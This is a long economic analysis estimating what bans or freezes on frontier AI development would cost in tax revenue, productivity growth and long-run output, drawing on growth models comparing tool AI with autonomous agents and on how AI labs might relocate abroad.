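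Average tax rates are appropriate for people who lose their whole income. Most AI engineers could find other well-paid work, so a pay cut is more realistic. An engineer whose pay drops from $800,000 to $500,000 loses income that the government would have taxed at close to the top rate, so a rate of 37% would be more accurate.

The timing of tax deductions also affects revenue. If a freeze stopped $100 billion of equipment investment, companies would lose $100 billion of immediate deductions and could owe up to $21 billion more corporate tax in the first year. That would more than cover the loss in the table, provided the companies had enough profit to tax.

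Capital gains tax needs a separate calculation. Under the earlier assumptions, a freeze would reduce household share wealth by about $6.9 trillion. If all of that were taxed at an effective rate of 9%, the government would eventually lose about $620 billion, but Americans hold many shares in retirement accounts and other forms that escape the tax. If half the shares escape it and people would have sold the rest over 20 years, the loss is about $16 billion a year. This overlaps slightly with the losses in the table, because the 15% rate already includes some tax on shareholders.

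The earlier estimate of Britain's lost output under a freeze was £0.75–1.5 billion. Taxes take about 35% of British GDP, and highly paid researchers pay a higher rate than average. At a rate of 40%, the Treasury would lose £0.3–0.6 billion a year.

### How much revenue AI growth would bring

In the longer run, the lost revenue depends on how AI would have affected the whole economy. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale modelled this in July 2026. In their scenario of slow AI growth, federal revenue in 2030 hardly changes. In the rapid scenario, GDP grows by 3.3% a year and revenue is up to $216 billion higher, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*. That is 3.3% above the CBO's baseline, but only about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit the CBO expects that year.

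TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) reports that the gain would be roughly twice as large if wages and capital income kept their present shares of the economy. To see why, suppose AI adds $100 billion to national income. If all of it went to well-paid workers, it would bring in $26 billion in tax at the rates above. If it all went to capital, and AI also turned $50 billion of existing wages into profit, the government would collect 15% of $150 billion, or $22.5 billion, but lose $13 billion in tax on the wages, for a net gain of $9.5 billion.

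Dynan and colleagues found the same effect over 30 years. If productivity grows by an extra percentage point a year and the richest fifth receive the gains as both pay and capital income, federal debt ends up lower by 94% of GDP. If all the gains go to capital, debt is lower by only 49% of GDP.

A ban would forgo only part of the $216 billion, because today's models would stay in use. If half of the extra growth in the rapid scenario needed more capable models, a ban would reduce 2030 revenue by about $108 billion. In the slow scenario, it would reduce revenue by almost nothing. The CBO's baseline already assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade, so a severe ban could push revenue slightly below it.

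### When a halt could protect revenue

AI could also reduce tax revenue. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, simulates an economy in which AI replaces all workers and another in which it replaces 10% of them. The simulations vary whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost.

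If AI is sold by a monopoly, most of the lost wages become profit, but corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to raise as much as the tax on those wages. If companies sell AI at cost, there is less profit to tax, and falling prices could reduce revenue further. Even if the displaced workers find other jobs with similar pay, the shock to the budget resembles that of a recession.

Price and Suresh stress that 84% of federal revenue came from individual and payroll taxes in 2024. This figure somewhat overstates the government's dependence on wages, because individual income tax also covers capital gains and dividends. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that the tax base would erode only if labour's share of income fell dramatically for many years, and that this is unlikely because displaced workers will find other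 jobs.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much income would move from wages to profit and how much new income AI would create. With tax rates of 25.9% on wages and 15% on capital income, each dollar that moves from wages to profit costs the government about 11 cents. AI has to create about 73 cents of new capital income to offset that loss. If wages are half of GDP and a tenth of them become profit, GDP has to rise by about 3.7% before revenue recovers. The rapid growth in the Yale scenario would restore revenue, but slower growth with heavy job losses would not.

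A freeze would protect revenue only if replacing workers on this scale required more capable models than those that already exist. Existing models would still replace some workers. If businesses in a country that froze development alone bought foreign models to replace staff, the government would lose the tax on those wages, while most of the AI companies' profits would go abroad. Britain is already close to that position because it relies on American models.

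## Finding how much productivity growth needs new frontier models

Existing models would keep raising productivity after a frontier freeze or a compute cap, because most businesses have only begun to use them. The productivity cost of a ban is therefore the difference between output if models keep improving and output if they stay as they are. That difference starts at zero on the day of the ban and may stay small for some time while businesses catch up with what today's models can do. Counting all of AI's expected contribution to growth as the cost of a ban would overstate the cost, because some of that growth would come from existing models.

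### How far existing models have spread

In the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey, the share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That is slightly more than businesses had expected. In the surveys up to May, between 20% and 23% thought they would be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. Last winter, the 18% of firms that used it employed 32% of workers, according to the Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

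Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the Bureau has changed its question. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that the share of firms with at least 250 employees that reported using AI rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026. Between those dates, the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function instead of only in producing goods or services. The average for these firms has since reached 40.7% under the same wording, which is real growth. Because of an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October 2026, which may affect the figures again.

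The Census figures are the best guide to the whole economy, though other sources give much higher numbers. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), but that figure covers only businesses in the payments company Ramp's transaction data, as Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*. In McKinsey's survey, 89% of organisations regularly used AI (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026), but more than a third of the respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion of revenue.

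Even firms that use AI mostly use it lightly. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 16% of American employees use it daily at work, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Where employers have introduced AI, 65% of employees say it has made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents report personal productivity gains, but only 37% report any effect on their organisation's profit, about the same as a year earlier. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten had seen no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years.

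National statistics so far are consistent with this. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) attributes the recent pickup in American productivity mainly to causes that predate generative AI, so recent growth is a poor measure of AI's contribution. Soto and colleagues point out that a faster programmer does not speed up a firm if the delay is elsewhere, and that gains from earlier general-purpose technologies came years after the investment.

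In June 2025, a software company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the company took ten months to get there, even though it put no limit on spending on AI tools. A developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI and reached about 1.5 times its old level as use accumulated. Heavy users gained far more, and light users gained nothing. Meanwhile, each reviewer had twice as many changes to check. New models released during those months may explain some of the gains, but a company that started today with fixed models would probably still see years of gains from heavier use and better organisation.

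### How much AI could add each year

Forecasts of the total gain differ by a factor of more than twenty, even leaving aside those in which AI replaces most workers and researchers. The lowest well-known one comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It concerns total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The method relies on Hulten's theorem: if a task makes up 1% of all costs and AI halves its cost, the whole economy becomes about 0.5% more productive. Over ten years:

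gain = share of tasks AI can do × share of those worth automating × cost saved × labour's share of costs

Acemoglu's inputs are roughly 19.9%, 22% (implied by the published result), 27% and 57%, which multiply to about 0.67%. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) calls this estimate deliberately conservative. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same formula with different inputs and get a result ten to twenty times as large.

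Economists at the OECD estimate how much AI will add to productivity growth by combining measured gains on particular tasks with each industry's exposure to AI and likely rate of adoption. Their estimates have risen. *Miracle or Myth?* gives 0.25–0.6 percentage points a year, while *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) gives as much as 0.9 points across 65 American industries. A related paper, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, gives 0.4–1.3 points, but for labour productivity, which also rises when workers get more equipment. The table takes the figures for Acemoglu and for Aghion and Bunel from a survey in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), and the Goldman Sachs figure from *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025).

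| Estimate | Percentage points a year | Measure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.05–0.07 | Total factor productivity | Task formula; few tasks worth automating |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | 0.25–0.6 | Total factor productivity | Task gains, exposure and adoption |
| Yotzov and colleagues | About 0.5 | Productivity at the respondent's firm | Executives' forecasts for three years |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Up to 0.9 | Total factor productivity | Model of 65 industries |
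| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68–1.3 | Total factor productivity | Task formula with higher inputs |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | Labour productivity | Gain once adoption is widespread |

An estimator has to work out which of the two curves each figure describes. Acemoglu's 27% saving comes from early studies of call-centre workers and writers, who used the models of the time. The resulting 0.66% therefore estimates the gain from fixed models. A freeze would preserve most of that gain, so it would be wrong to subtract it from growth as the cost of a ban. The OECD figures also start from measured gains, so they too are closer to the lower curve than they may seem. The lower curve has also risen since 2024. In October 2026 Acemoglu acknowledged that AI agents had arrived sooner than expected, though their adoption in production remained slow, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025).

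### Separating the two curves

Only one experiment provides numbers for both curves. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers realistic tasks, and randomly assigned each of them one of 13 models or none. Having any model raised earnings per minute by 81%. Each additional year of model progress cut the time a task took by 8%. Merali put both results into Acemoglu's formula. After five more years of progress, which stand for the average of the decade, workers with AI would be 175% more productive than workers without it:

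0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57 = 20%

If models stay fixed, the 175% falls back to 81% and the gain drops to 9%. By this calculation, a freeze would remove slightly more than half of AI's contribution. At the end of the decade, the gain would be 36% with new models and 9% without them, so new models would account for about three quarters of it.

The 20% estimate is probably too high. Merali assumes that every task AI can do is worth automating. Using Acemoglu's estimate that only 22% of them are would shrink the totals to about 4.4% with improving models and 2% with fixed ones. Merali's calculation also uses the increase in speed where the formula needs the cost saved. Someone who works 1.81 times as fast saves 45% of the time, not 81%, and no improvement can save more than 100%. If the calculation used time saved but still assumed that every task AI can do is automated, the gain by mid-decade would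 be 7.2% with improving models and 5.1% with fixed ones, so new models would account for only 30% of it.

Both versions keep the share of tasks that AI can do at 19.9%, a judgement from 2023. If better models can do more kinds of work, more of the gain depends on them. A range of 30% to 70% seems fair for the share of the gain that needs new models.

Merali also found signs of unused value in existing models. Experts rated the best models' unaided answers above 6 out of 7, but people working with AI scored about 4.3 however good their model was, so participants seem to have made the best answers worse. Firms could therefore gain a lot just by learning when not to edit a model's work.

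### What users lose when they lose the best model

In June 2026 the American government accidentally created a small version of a freeze when an export-control directive made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, three days after its release. Most users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 throughout. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests that projects accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Ordinary upgrades earlier and later in the year made no clear difference either. Developers who upgraded completed 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

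This is good evidence that losing the newest model for a few weeks does little harm, but weaker evidence about a freeze lasting years. An 8% yearly improvement comes to only about 2% over a three-month upgrade, which is well inside Hua's margin of error. The measure also had little room to rise, since projects already accepted about 95% of the pull requests, nearly always because the developer who wrote one also approved it. Hua thinks the result is mainly due to developers giving AI tasks that older models can already do. They may give it harder ones as they learn what newer models can do.

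He and colleagues likewise found no clear extra gain for AI users after three model releases. However, after the last release the comparison group was only the 36 developers in the company still working without AI, and the method could not detect improvements that reached everybody at once. Output rose across the company in early 2026, perhaps partly because of better models.

The prices people pay suggest that the best model is worth a good deal to some of them. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that running a standard set of tests cost $5,631 with Claude Fable 5 and $712 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that had scored about five points below the best closed one. Many customers still paid the higher price. *State of AI* (2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, businesses with critical tasks accept high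 prices while hobbyists look for cheap models.

Users also switch quickly. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found, using data from the same marketplace, that demand for an improved model settles within a few weeks of its release, though many users combine several models. Fable 5's users left it within a day of the directive. When it came back, they named it in only 27% of their pull requests, down from 82%. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found people using old and new versions of open-weight models side by side. An older model, then, is good enough for much everyday work.

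The case for a bigger loss rests on work that older models could not do. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. For software tasks this was about an hour in March 2025, and METR reported in November 2026 that it had reached as much as 27 hours. In mathematics, AI systems proved conjectures in 2026 that had been open for decades, which the models of 2024 could not have done. Merali's experiment largely misses such abilities because participants used a plain chatbot with few tools. On tasks with several steps, the yearly improvement was 4.8%, too small to distinguish from zero. Judged by that experiment, a freeze in early 2025 would have appeared to cause little loss, but it would have prevented nearly all of this autonomous work. A freeze now may also appear to cause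 little loss while preventing work that current models cannot do.

### Open models, falling prices and the three bans

Open-weight models match the best closed models from a few months earlier. DeepSeek R1 roughly equalled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, but behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both comparisons rely on benchmarks and were made when open models were closest to the closed ones, so the usual lag is probably longer, perhaps close to the four to eight months that the AI Futures Project gives for China as a whole.

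The price of a given capability falls at the same time, though unevenly. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 96% less than the $15 charged for the o1 preview. Kimi K3 cost 35% less than Opus 4.8 on the same tests, but answered at little more than half the speed.

AI prices could keep falling under a frontier freeze. That would make more tasks worth automating, which would raise both the 22% in Acemoglu's formula and the lower curve.

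Merali attributes 56% of the yearly improvement to larger training runs and 44% to better methods and users' growing experience. If a compute cap stopped only the growth in training runs, nearly half of the improvement would continue. This estimate is optimistic for the first few years, because small new models would have to catch up with large existing ones before they added anything. The split is also imprecise, and better methods often come from large experiments.

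A narrow ban would keep the country close to the upper curve if the regulator granted licences readily and the next large gains did not depend on the banned kinds of system.

### Ten years of output under three paths

Suppose an economy of $30 trillion has no other source of growth, and improving models would add 0.5% of that amount each year. That rate is near the middle of the estimates and about what executives expect. By year ten, output would be 5% higher, at $31.5 trillion. If 30% of the gain depends on new models, a permanent freeze costs 0.3 × 5% × $30 trillion, or $450 billion, in year ten. If the freeze lasts two years and progress then resumes at its old pace, the economy stays two years behind on that part of the gain, which costs 0.3 × 1% × $30 trillion, or $90 billion a year.

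| | 30% of the gain needs new models | 70% needs new models |
|---|---|---|
| Output in year ten, continued progress | $31.50 trillion | $31.50 trillion |
| Output in year ten, two-year freeze | $31.41 trillion | $31.29 trillion |
| Output in year ten, permanent freeze | $31.05 trillion | $30.45 trillion |
| Ten-year loss, two-year freeze (present value at 3%) | $0.7 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| Ten-year loss, permanent freeze (present value at 3%) | $2.0 trillion | $4.7 trillion |

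Under a permanent freeze, the productivity loss exceeds the $60 billion a year of lost investment output by the second year and keeps growing, while the AI industry's workers and capital would eventually move to other uses. For a long ban, the productivity loss is probably the largest item in the estimate.

The losses depend as much on the yearly gain as on the share that needs new models. If the gain is 1 percentage point a year, every loss in the table doubles, and at 1.3 points it is 2.6 times as large. If businesses need three years to put a new model to use, the ten-year loss from a permanent freeze falls by about half, to $1.0 trillion or $2.3 trillion, but only because more of the loss comes after the tenth year.

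A two-year freeze could also cost much less than the table shows. Researchers might keep improving their methods during the freeze, or copy what foreign laboratories had learned. If the country fully caught up within two years of resuming, the total would be $0.2 trillion to $0.4 trillion. The cost of a short halt therefore depends more on whether the country catches up than on how useful new models are.

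The next table gives the loss in year ten if each ban is permanent. The 10% for a narrow ban is an assumption to allow for refused and delayed licences. The lower figure for a compute cap assumes that better methods keep contributing their 44%.

| | Narrow ban | Frontier freeze | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gain from new models lost | 10% | 100% | 56–100% |
| Output lost if 30% of the gain needs new models | $45 billion | $450 billion | $250–450 billion |
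| Output lost if 70% does | $105 billion | $1,050 billion | $590–1,050 billion |

Britain's economy is about £3 trillion, so by the same arithmetic a freeze would cost it £45 billion to £105 billion in year ten, but only if British businesses could not buy better models from abroad.

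## Comparing long-run growth with tool AI and with autonomous AI

A permanent freeze is estimated to cost about 1% to 3% of output in year ten if AI only helps people work faster. If future AI could replace workers and researchers outright, population size would no longer limit growth, and a country that gave up such AI could lose far more. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for RAND, Sytsma (2025) simulated an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 in two scenarios. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents are at least as productive as the average worker, and companies can run as many as their computers allow.

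### How the model produces output and ideas

Output in Tool World depends on physical capital (K), human workers (H) and technology (A):

output = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

With 1% more workers or 1% better technology, output rises by about 0.65%. Agent World adds N agents to the workforce, each doing the work of ω people:

output = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ω × N))^0.65

Sytsma varies ω, the number of people whose work one agent can do, from 1 to 10, partly because an agent can work round the clock. If a country with 100 million workers adds 50 million agents, each doing the work of two people, its effective workforce doubles and output rises by 57% before anyone invests in more capital.

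The number of agents is the stock of computing hardware multiplied by χ, the number of agents that each unit of hardware can run. The economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year on this hardware, and its price falls by 15% a year. Agents produce output, some of which is spent on hardware to run more agents. From some year between 2026 and 2030, χ also rises as hardware gets cheaper, which represents agents helping to create more agents.

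Technology improves through research:

growth rate of A = λ × R ÷ A^φ

R is the effective number of researchers, and λ is set so that technology grows by 0.9% a year in 2025. With φ at 0.45, each doubling of A makes a researcher about 27% less productive. (Sytsma's formula and description differ on the exponent, but either way new ideas get harder to find.)

In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. With a 50% gain, a million researchers might do the work of 1.5 million. In Agent World, AI agents are themselves researchers, and each does the work of 1 to 20 people. Ten million agents, each equivalent to two people, would raise R, the effective number of researchers, from 1 million to 21 million. The country could then add more agents without training more people.

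### Results and the inputs that drive them

Across 1,000 simulations, Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6 points. By 2045 its GDP was on average about 3.6 times as large, but a few runs with explosive growth pull that average up. The median growth rates, 4.6% for Agent World and 2.0% for Tool World, imply a better central figure of about 1.65 times. Tool World grew slightly faster in about 2% of runs, where agents were few and not much more productive than people.

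Sytsma used a machine-learning method to find which inputs best predicted the difference in growth. The best predictor was χ, followed by the share of GDP spent on computing hardware and the productivity of agents in research. The value of χ is close to a guess. Sytsma varied it a thousandfold, partly based on an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, one H100 running all day could support about four agents working human hours. With the most optimistic χ in the simulations, a hundred H100s support only one agent. If the brain estimate is right, the simulations have far too few agents and understate Agent World's growth.

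Growth hardly improves when agents make up less than a quarter of researchers. When they make up at least 90%, the economy grows at least 15 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's by 2045, though another figure in the study puts the gap at more than 30 points. In most runs, Agent World takes 10 to 15 years to pull ahead of Tool World.

Sytsma also calculated that Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP to make up for its lower output. For a $30 trillion economy, that is a total of $36 trillion to $84 trillion in present value over the whole period to 2045. The lower figure is for a very cautious planner, who gives most weight to the runs in which agents add little. Every run assumes that agents are safe, so this planner does not consider the risk of catastrophe.

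These totals depend heavily on Sytsma's discount rate of 8%. For two economies growing steadily at the median rates, the 20-year difference is worth about 3 times annual GDP when discounted at 8% and about 5.5 times at 3%. If the difference in growth continues after 2045, Sytsma's estimate of the required benefit rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

In a related result, bringing forward by one year the date when agents can start to replicate is worth about 60% of GDP at the median. This includes growth that needs no agents, because the calculation moves the whole economy forward a year. The same method would value a one-year shift at about 20% of GDP in an economy growing steadily at 2%, which leaves about 40% for agents. A two-year delay would therefore cost about 80% of GDP, or $24 trillion. This is much more than the $0.7 trillion to $1.7 trillion estimated earlier for a two-year freeze,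 because here AI replaces workers and the country never catches up.

### Why Tool World is not a country with a ban

None of the three bans would turn a country into Tool World. In Tool World, AI adds only 0.2 percentage points a year to growth because it makes researchers more productive but not other workers, such as programmers or call-centre staff. The estimates in the previous section put AI's contribution at about 0.5 points a year, mostly from helping those other workers with everyday tasks.

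A freeze or a compute cap would also leave today's agents legal. In Sytsma's model, agents multiply because hardware gets cheaper and companies buy more of it, and neither ban would stop that. If existing agents can fully replace people in some jobs, part of Agent World's growth would still happen. Under a narrow ban, most of it might still happen if the regulator licensed autonomous agents for ordinary work. ControlAI's prohibition on AI that improves AI would keep agents out of AI research, but they could still research drugs or batteries.

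Sytsma presents the Agent World result as an upper bound on the benefits of autonomous AI, though growth after 2045 could make the long-run difference from tool AI larger. The scenario assumes that developers have made agents safe, that displaced workers cause no disruption and that agents can replace people in every task. It also doesn't explicitly limit the number of agents by the electricity available. The result is therefore not a forecast of growth without a ban. Using it to estimate the cost of a ban would require weighting it by the scenario's probability and subtracting the expected losses from a catastrophe.

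The model also has only one economy, so it does not cover the case where one country halts frontier AI development while others continue. That country could benefit from foreign discoveries, or it could fall too far behind to recover.

### How ideas from abroad reduce the loss

Unlike a worker or a machine, an idea can be used in any number of countries at once. If AI agents in the United States discovered a better battery, British factories could make it too, perhaps after paying for a patent licence. A British ban on autonomous AI would therefore not cut Britain off from discoveries made by autonomous AI elsewhere.

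Suppose other countries' technology pulls ahead by a fixed amount g each year, while a fraction d of the existing gap closes through imitation, trade and published research. After t years the gap is:

gap = (g ÷ d) × (1 − e^(−d × t))

The gap stops growing once the amount that closes each year equals the amount added. The table applies this to the median growth rates of Agent World and Tool World, with g set to 0.025, and converts the gap from logarithms to percentages. The calculation assumes the ban does not slow progress abroad.

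| Share of the gap that closes each year | Time for half of a gap to close | Output in 2045 below the level without a ban |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 40% |
| 5% | 14 years | 27% |
| 14% | 5 years | 16% |
| 30% | 2.3 years | 8% |

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) gives 14% as an illustrative rate for the spread of ideas between countries and 30% as the fastest plausible rate. Both figures are weak evidence because they are based on how quickly research becomes obsolete, not on how quickly ideas have moved between countries. If 14% is right, a country with a ban would produce about 2.1 times as much in 2045 as in 2025, compared with 2.5 times without the ban and 1.5 times with the ban if no ideas crossed the border.

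The table understates the loss from banning agents. Agent World's growth comes partly from agents' discoveries and partly from their ordinary work, and a country that bans agents cannot copy that work. If only half of Agent World's yearly lead comes from discoveries, the loss at 14% rises from 16% to 29%. Some discoveries might also be useless without agents, such as a design for a factory that needs thousands of agents to run it.

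The United States would benefit less than Britain, because an American ban would slow discoveries in other countries. If the ban halved the extra growth abroad, American output in 2045 would also be 29% below the level without a ban, even if all of that growth came from ideas. Other countries would lose output too, but an estimate of the cost to the United States would not include their losses.

### How early leads compound between countries

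*Decisive Economic Advantage* is mainly about the opposite possibility, that a leading country pulls further and further ahead. Sytsma models a leader and a follower that differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. When hardware is plentiful, the main equations are:

change in quality gap = a × quality gap + β × use gap

change in use gap = ρ × quality gap + b × use gap

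Imitation shrinks the gaps by making a and b negative. Wider use produces experience that improves AI (β), and better AI encourages wider use (ρ). When a and b are both negative, the lead grows if β × ρ is larger than a × b. For example, if a and b are both −0.2, a × b is 0.04. The lead then shrinks if β and ρ are both 0.1, since their product is 0.01, and grows if they are both 0.3, since their product is 0.09. If AI speeds up its own improvement enough, a is positive and the lead can grow even without the feedback between use and improvement. Scarce hardware slows the leader at first, but the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware.

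Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The lead faded in about a fifth of them, regardless of the length of the head start. In about half, the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. Where investment responded quickly, this gap emerged in 46% of runs with a 3-month head start and 62% with a 24-month one. Of all the runs with a hundredfold gap, 96% included self-improving AI.

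These shares depend on the assumed parameter ranges, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma draws the parameter a at random from −0.30 to 0.50, which means the model assumes that AI speeds up its own improvement in nearly two thirds of the runs. β and ρ range from 0 to 1, with no data to support those ranges. A more cautious range for a would produce far fewer extreme gaps.

The simulations suggest that a country planning a two-year halt should worry more about self-improving AI than about the exact length of the halt. If China needed a year to catch up with American companies after they stopped, it might be about a year ahead when they resumed. That lead would fade under ordinary competition but could become permanent if AI were improving itself. Sytsma also tested whether a follower could recover by restricting the leader's access to technology and hardware once the leader was five times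 as rich. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% with it. Acting earlier worked better, so a country that halts hoping others will follow should decide in advance when it would resume.

A hundredfold gap mainly measures relative power. It requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years, but the follower need not become poorer than it is today. Adding the gap to the cost of a ban would count the rival's gain as a loss to the country.

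### Fast growth with a slower frontier

Some people who expect explosive growth from AI also want to slow it down. *AI 2040* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario still has GDP growth of about 85% by 2032–33. The AI Futures Project recommends the deal and presents its effects as predictions. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. The Semafor reporter thought that even today's AI could drive years of growth if companies built enough data centres.

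Plan A supports a ban on superintelligence alone much better than it supports a freeze. The fast growth it forecasts comes from AI that is better than leading human experts but short of superintelligence, and a freeze today would prevent anyone from training that AI. If the forecast is right, a country that banned only superintelligence might lose little growth for a decade, while one that froze development could lose most of an economic boom. The forecast growth also takes place under an international agreement, with dozens of companies sharing research, so it is poor evidence about a country that stops while its rivals keep advancing.

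Many economists doubt that any AI would produce such growth soon. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are exploding but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They argue that it would require automation to spread quickly through the whole economy and spending to stay on the goods that AI can produce. Companies would also have to invest and find buyers, cyberattacks would have to do little damage, and AI research would have to accelerate technology explosively. They think at least some of these conditions will not be met, and suggest 4% to 5% growth as a more reasonable baseline, which would double output in about 15 years.

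That is almost exactly Agent World's median growth rate of 4.6%, so even these sceptics do not rule out a large loss from a ban, though they give a reason to prefer the median result to the 3.6-fold average. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, presents a wider range for the period to 2030. AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth in its modest scenario, and growth reaches double digits only in its extreme one.

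The economists' main argument is that bottlenecks, which *A.I. and Our Economic Future* calls "weak links", limit how much AI can raise output. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because computers speed up only part of their work. Suppose AI does half of the work in an economy, and people's half takes as long as before. If AI works at twice human speed, output rises by a third. Even at 100 times human speed, output does not quite double. Automating research may not remove these limits. Trammell and Korinek conclude that it would accelerate an economic transformation but might not be enough to cause one.

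Potlogea and Ho (2025) are more optimistic in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They report that surges in growth come more easily than expected in Epoch AI's model of AI automation. The dispute is largely about how many tasks AI will take over and how soon, which also affects the cost of a freeze. In the example above, extending AI from half of the work to 80% of it would raise output by a quarter, even if AI still worked at only twice human speed.

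## Judging how many firms and researchers would move abroad

If one country halts frontier AI development while others continue, the same people may carry on some of the work abroad. The country would then lose their income as well as the models, and the ban would do less to prevent superintelligence. How much work would leave depends on which parts of a company have to move, because files can be moved much faster than people, and people much faster than power stations.

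Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish where a company is headquartered from where it produces. Of the 137 elements into which they divide the AI supply chain, companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine, but activity in Switzerland accounts for only one. Companies headquartered in Vietnam are linked to one, while activity in Vietnam accounts for four. A ban on training inside a country would therefore cover different activity from a ban on training by its companies, and companies would escape the two bans in different ways.

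### What can move, and how fast

| What moves | Time needed | Main cost | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal headquarters | Months | Tax and legal fees | Tax law; bans that cover anyone selling in the country |
| Model weights | Minutes to hours | Almost nothing | Export controls |
| Researchers | Weeks to a year | Relocation pay; staff who refuse to go | Visas; families; rules that bind citizens abroad |
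| New data centres | Two to four years | Income lost through delay | Power; permits; chip licences |
| Existing data centres | Months for the chips; the buildings stay | 20–30% of the investment, plus idle time | Power at the new site; chip licences |

A laboratory would gain little by moving only its headquarters abroad. American tax law generally treats a company as American if its old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent after the move, unless it does substantial business in the new country. Aguirre's proposed pause would also cover any company that does business in the United States, so a laboratory could escape it only by giving up its American customers.

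Model weights, the trained parameters, are the easiest part to move. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can send in under half an hour. The law is the only real obstacle, and the directive that made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 suggests that the US government is willing to use it. But with only the weights, a company could just sell an existing model, which all three versions of the ban would allow at home anyway. To train a better one abroad, it would need chips and electricity there.

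*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that an AI data centre with permits and a source of power takes about 22 months to start operating in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Reaching full capacity takes roughly another year. If a sudden ban prompted a company to start building abroad, even the fastest site would take almost three years to reach full capacity, by which time a two-year halt would have ended.

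Delay is also the largest cost in their financial model. A year's delay takes about $540 million off the value of a 100-megawatt American site worth $10 billion, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. At that rate, the ten extra months in Britain would take off about 5% of the site's value. The Emirates look better, but the estimate of 22 months leaves out the war with Iran. In a scenario where a prolonged war delays construction by a year and raises insurance and building costs, a site there is worth 7.8% less than an American one.

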